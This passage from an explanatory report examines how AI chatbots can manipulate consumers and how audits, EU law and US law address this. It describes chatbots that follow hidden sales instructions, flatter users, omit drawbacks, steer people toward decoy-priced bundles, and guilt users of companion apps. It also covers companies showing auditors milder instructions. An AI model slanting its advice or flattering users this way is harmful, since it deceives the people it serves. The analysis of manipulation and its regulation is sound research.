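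In the hotel task, the tutorial group chose the featured hotels less often but rated the chatbot as more truthful. Such training fits best with the view that chatbots mostly inform people, since it can explain why a chatbot sounds persuasive and may help users correct for flattery. But a general tutorial can't tell users which hotel is paying for promotion or how far a particular bank has slanted its advice.

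A warning can be timed to a specific moment in a conversation. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a warning that appeared at the right moment. Readers in the book experiment got their warning before the chat began, and it had little effect. Timing may explain the difference, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

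A timely warning requires software that recognises manipulation as it happens. Fan and colleagues note that such tools catch obvious persuasion fairly well but miss subtle cues. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It would issue 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings, or might assume that a reply without one was safe.

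### When good and bad advice both sound reasonable

A chatbot could also prompt people to think before they choose. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial in August 2025 with 3,793 British and American adults. Participants made imaginary decisions designed to bring out well-known errors of judgement. One group had no chatbot, a second could consult one if they wished, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth had to consult a version that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

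In one decision, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a library was offering a better room for free. Those who had paid $300 for the hotel were more likely to keep it than those who had paid $30, although neither group could get the money back. In another, a taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Many of the people who learned that the trip had gone badly switched to the less reliable route for next time. People also saw a random number and then estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day.

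| Irrelevant information | Its effect without a chatbot | Its effect when people had to consult one |
|---|---|---|
| They had paid $300 for the hotel, not $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| The better route had turned out badly | 32 points | 10 points |
| The random number was 50,000, not 100 | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

The last result is the least surprising, since a chatbot can supply the right number. In the other two decisions, its advice seems to have helped people reason better.

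The advice backfired when people chose a magazine subscription. Online access cost $59, and print with online access cost $125. Half of the participants also saw print alone for $125, a decoy of the kind sellers add to make the bundle look like a bargain. The decoy made people who had to consult a chatbot more likely to choose the bundle, but it didn't have that effect on people without one.

When the team tried out the chatbot, it correctly identified the decoy and warned that it pushes people towards the bundle, but then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. Without the decoy, it had called the bundle's price a trick to make the cheap option look better. Nobody had told this chatbot to sell anything. A shop could therefore add a decoy to its price list to get even an honest assistant to recommend the option the shop wants to sell.

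Prompts to reflect were less effective than direct advice. They did not clearly reduce the effect of the wasted $300, and they helped less with the taxi routes. They did make people more consistent about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, but only when the questions came in a particular order. The benefits of the chatbot's help did not last, and the groups did equally well when everyone later faced similar decisions alone, about gym classes and a cinema ticket.

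Only 65% of people who got the reflective chatbot finished the survey, compared with 94% of those who got no chatbot. The people who stayed may have been unusually patient, and a shop would be reluctant to annoy so many customers. People who object to manipulation still have a reason to like the chatbot's prompts, because they leave the reasoning to the user. But a user who reasons carefully from a one-sided description will probably reach the seller's conclusion.

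### Keeping promotion out of the recommendation

Labels and warnings leave the biased recommendation in place, so the user has to correct for it. A company could instead keep the bias out of the recommendation. For example, a shop could use one program to recommend bikes without access to profit margins or sponsors' names, and another to place ads outside the answer. The ads would still compete for the customer's attention, but they would not change the recommendation.

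DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, similarly argues that lawmakers concentrate on particular influences on particular choices, when the underlying problem is that companies profit from taking users' time, attention and money. Separating promotion from advice deals with part of that problem, but it would not stop a shop from leaving a rival's bike out of its catalogue, or a developer from training a model to prefer the developer's own products.

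Another possible rule is that the assistant must treat the options equally. A shop could require it to give the price, main drawback and most suitable buyer for every bike. The shop shouldn't require equal praise or equally long warnings, because faulty brakes deserve a longer warning than an ugly saddle. A better check is to change which bike the shop is promoting and see whether the descriptions change. If the assistant mentions one bike's noisy flywheel only when the shop is promoting another bike, the promotion is affecting what it tells buyers.

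Outside auditors could do this on a large scale. Suppose a phone company's assistant recommends the unlimited plan to 30% of test customers without its sales instruction and to 60% with it. The number of test conversations an auditor needs with each version is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and the constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The auditor needs about 40 conversations if the instruction raises the rate from 30% to 60%, but about 1,400 if it raises the rate only to 35%. That many conversations would be expensive with human mystery shoppers but cheap with simulated customers.

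A company might show an auditor milder chatbot instructions than the ones it uses with customers, so the auditor would also need to see records of real conversations. An audit of instructions also can't detect sycophancy, which can occur without any instruction. To test for it, an auditor could describe the same quarrel from each partner's side and check whether the chatbot tells both of them they are right.

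These measures remove the hidden motive, so they matter most to people who think manipulation is wrong even when the buyer is happy. They also help if chatbots mostly inform people, because an adviser with no stake in the sale leaves less bias to correct. A supporter of the endorsement test would want to know whether customers end up happier with their bikes, which an audit doesn't measure.

### Second thoughts after the choice

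A shop that lets customers return a bike easily doesn't have to decide whether its chatbot manipulated them. A customer can ride the bike for a week and decide for herself whether to keep it. A return policy like this comes close to putting the endorsement test into practice, but it has the same weakness as the test, because she may not know what the chatbot left out.

With other decisions, people can only reconsider before they act. Nobody can take back an angry message once an ex-partner has read it. A chatbot that has helped to write one could suggest waiting until morning to send it. The delay matters little in a quarrel, but it could harm someone who needs a doctor.

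Waiting may calm someone's anger without changing a belief that a chatbot gave them. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn had Americans talk about packaging with characters that included an animated beluga whale. About two months later, after another session in between, those assigned to the whale still chose more sustainable products than people who had talked to nobody. However, only half of the participants returned, and the other characters had no clear lasting effect.

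Companies can also ask people to confirm a choice after they have tried what they chose. The EU may soon require this for free trials under the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026. In Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), a set of expert comments, the law professor Christoph Busch explains that customers would get a reminder when a free trial ended and would pay only if they expressly agreed to continue. At present, someone who forgets to cancel counts as a satisfied subscriber. Busch notes that a company could avoid the rule by charging one euro for the trial.

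A follow-up question should come with the relevant facts. A phone company could show customers their data use and the price of the cheapest plan that would have covered it, and then ask whether they would choose the same plan again.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But the ban is much narrower than that goal because it applies only when several conditions are all met.

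If the man whom a retailer's chatbot flattered into buying the $1,500 bike lived in the EU, Article 5(1)(a) would apply to his case roughly like this:

| Condition | The bike conversation |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system | Yes, the retailer deploys the chatbot |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, since the instruction is hidden but everything the chatbot says about the bikes is true |
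| The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially | Probably, if the instruction greatly increases sales of the dearer bike |
| It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, since he heard little about the cheaper bike but could have looked it up |
| They make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Likely, but hard to prove for one buyer |
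| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful |

The second condition may not cover a chatbot that flatters people only because of how its developer trained it, since "purposefully" suggests that somebody meant to manipulate them. The third condition is wider because it covers effects that nobody intended.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in shopping cases. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on people's health or financial interests, so financial loss can count. But $1,000 is probably not a significant harm to a man who can afford it and enjoys the bike. Under the recital, ordinary advertising that complies with other laws is also not in itself prohibited manipulation.

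The Commission published guidelines on the ban on 4 February 2025, but they are not binding, according to *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). Under the guidelines, whether a harm is significant depends partly on how severe it is, how vulnerable the people affected are and whether it can be reversed. A bike that the buyer can return for a full refund is therefore a weak case for significant harm. The case would be stronger if the man had borrowed the money at a high interest rate.

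The number of victims might also matter. If the chatbot talked 10,000 customers into spending an extra $1,000 each, they would lose $10 million in total. The Act covers significant harm to a group as well as to one person, so an authority could argue that the combined loss qualifies. The retailer would reply that many small losses don't add up to a significant harm to anyone. Companies can't be sure where the limit is until a court settles the question.

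Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. According to EPR's summary, it covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban can apply even if the technique isn't manipulative, but only if the system distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The bike buyer's hard year is probably not enough for this ban to protect him, unless it has left him with a disability or in serious financial trouble.

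The payday loan experiment fits better, because the user's vulnerability was economic and the debt could do lasting damage. If a lender in the EU deployed a chatbot that promoted such loans to people in that position, an authority would have a much stronger case against the lender than against the bike shop.

Zhong et al. (2024), in *Regulating AI*, agree with other critics that Article 5's protection is inadequate, and they propose changes to both bans. They also define the techniques the Act mentions, with examples from psychology and behavioural economics. Clearer definitions would help with the second condition in the table, but the bike sale would still not meet the last one.

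The ban fits awkwardly with the three views. It aims to protect autonomy, as critics of manipulation want, but it also requires harm, which they think is unnecessary for manipulation to be wrong. It doesn't use the endorsement test either. A buyer's satisfaction may be evidence that he wasn't harmed, but someone who happily hands his savings to a fraudulent fund has still suffered significant harm.

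### Consumer law asks for less proof

The bike buyer would be better protected by the EU's older consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive selling to consumers, whatever technology the seller uses. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the directive as a general safety net that applies before, during and after a purchase.

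Authorities enforcing the directive generally have to show that a practice was misleading or aggressive and was likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. They don't have to show significant harm, and they can judge the practice as a whole, as Susser and colleagues recommend, without proving what an individual buyer was thinking.

True statements can mislead if the seller leaves out something important. The bookshop that hid its sponsorship would likely break this rule, and the directive specifically bans search results that conceal paid placement. The bike shop has a better defence, because customers expect shops to want to sell them things and shops don't normally have to reveal their margins. An authority might have to argue that the chatbot presented itself as an impartial adviser.

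Consumers need even less proof to use the right of withdrawal. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who buys something online can usually cancel the purchase within 14 days of receiving it, without giving a reason.

| Rule | What someone must show about the bike sale |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's ban | Manipulation that impaired buyers' decisions and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm |
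| The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A misleading or aggressive practice likely to change an average consumer's decision |
| The right of withdrawal | An online purchase, cancelled within 14 days |

The man could send the bike back whether the chatbot had manipulated him, the bike was too big for his flat, or he had changed his mind. The retailer would have no reason to argue about what its chatbot said. He might have to pay for the return, and the retailer could deduct money from his refund if he had used the bike more than he needed to test it.

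The 14-day right to cancel doesn't cover everything a chatbot might sell. It doesn't apply to flights or to hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so a traveller who took a sponsored flight at twice the price would usually have to keep it. A reader usually loses the right to cancel an ebook purchase once she has agreed to an immediate download and acknowledged that this ends the right. For services such as a phone plan, the 14 days normally start when the customer signs the contract, so they may end before she sees her first bill.

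The right of withdrawal serves the endorsement test better than any other rule here, because it lets the buyer's later judgement decide whether the purchase stands. It therefore doesn't help people who never find out what they missed. Someone who believes that manipulation wrongs even satisfied buyers would still want the directive's ban on misleading practices, since authorities can enforce it without a customer complaint.

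### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The Commission presented its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, keeping most of its content and adding new rules for digital markets. Because it would be a regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member states. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would also let the Commission enforce the rules itself in some large cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

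Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Act would also ban 62 practices in all circumstances. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, ten of them are dark patterns, such as falsely suggesting that a product is scarce or presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. A chatbot can do both in conversation. Article 10 does not require proof of significant harm, but it refers to how traders design, organise and operate an interface. Courts may have to decide how far that covers a chatbot that generates new wording for each customer.

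The proposal would also widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer beyond age, disability and credulity to include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair someone's judgement. The bike buyer's hard year might well qualify, though it probably wouldn't under the AI Act. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome another clarification, that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer's decision. Authorities could then more easily object to a companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye, even if the app sells them nothing at that moment.

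Article 26 covers AI agents that can make purchases for people. On first use, the customer would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. A customer could, for example, let the agent buy household goods under €30 without confirmation. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would always have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the effect as reserving autonomy for agents without conflicts of interest.

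Disclosure alone may achieve little, as the book and fund experiments suggest, and customers may learn to press "confirm" without reading. The rule may affect companies more than customers. An agent funded by subscriptions could order detergent while its user slept, but one funded by commissions would need her to confirm the order first. A provider that wanted to offer the more convenient service would have to give up the commissions.

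The proposal has gaps that matter for chatbots. Article 26 applies only to software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract. It would not cover a chatbot that only recommends a bike and leaves the customer to order it. It would also exclude financial services, so it would not cover the chatbot that talked investors into the worse of two funds.

The Act would also restrict targeted advertising less than the Commission had considered. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposed article protects children and bars the use of specially protected data, such as health records. So an advertiser might still be able to target a man because he told a chatbot he feels he deserves a treat.

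Consumer groups and retailers want different changes. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, estimates that unfair digital practices cause at least €7.9 billion in financial harm a year, and wants companies to design for fairness by default. DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer group, has warned that people using chatbots may not realise they have agreed to a contract. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations ask lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, and to avoid new burdens for businesses that already comply.

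The Commission estimates that the Act and its new enforcement rules could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). That is more than BEUC's minimum estimate of the harm, so neither figure can be very precise.

As of December 2026, the Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and according to Busch and colleagues' commentary, all of them would be binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, the 2005 directive continues to apply.

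### The United States

American regulators rely mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has long held that a small loss to a large number of people can be substantial. If a chatbot cost 10,000 customers $1,000 each, the FTC would therefore find it easier to show enough harm than regulators would under the AI Act, but it would still have to show that customers could not have avoided the loss by comparing prices.

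The FTC has used these powers and related laws against dark patterns. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. But two months earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down an FTC rule that would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up.

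States have added narrower rules. California's privacy law doesn't recognise consent that a company obtained through a dark pattern. Since 2019, the state has also banned passing off a bot as human to sell people something. Neither rule would do much to protect users of the bookshop's chatbot, who know they are talking to a machine but don't know whose book it is promoting.

A federal proposal would go further. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes duties that providers could not ask users to waive. Providers' agents would have to avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, follow users' instructions and keep auditable records, and providers could not use people's data for advertising. These duties would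 apply even if a user was happy with what the agent bought, so the draft is closer to the manipulation view than to the endorsement test.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects such rules to push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. People who can't pay might then lose access to the best agents. OpenAI makes this argument in favor of its ads. The rules are also still only a discussion draft, and Tech Policy Press points out that Congress never adopted earlier proposals to regulate digital platforms.

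Warner's draft would also require large platforms to work with independent agents, so a shopper could use her own assistant at a shop instead of the shop's. A court decision has already made this somewhat easier. Legal 500 reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. The court held that, under the federal law against computer misuse, the user who directed the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems. An independent agent could compare the shop's bikes with its rivals' and ignore the shop's flattery, but the user would still need to know who was paying the agent.
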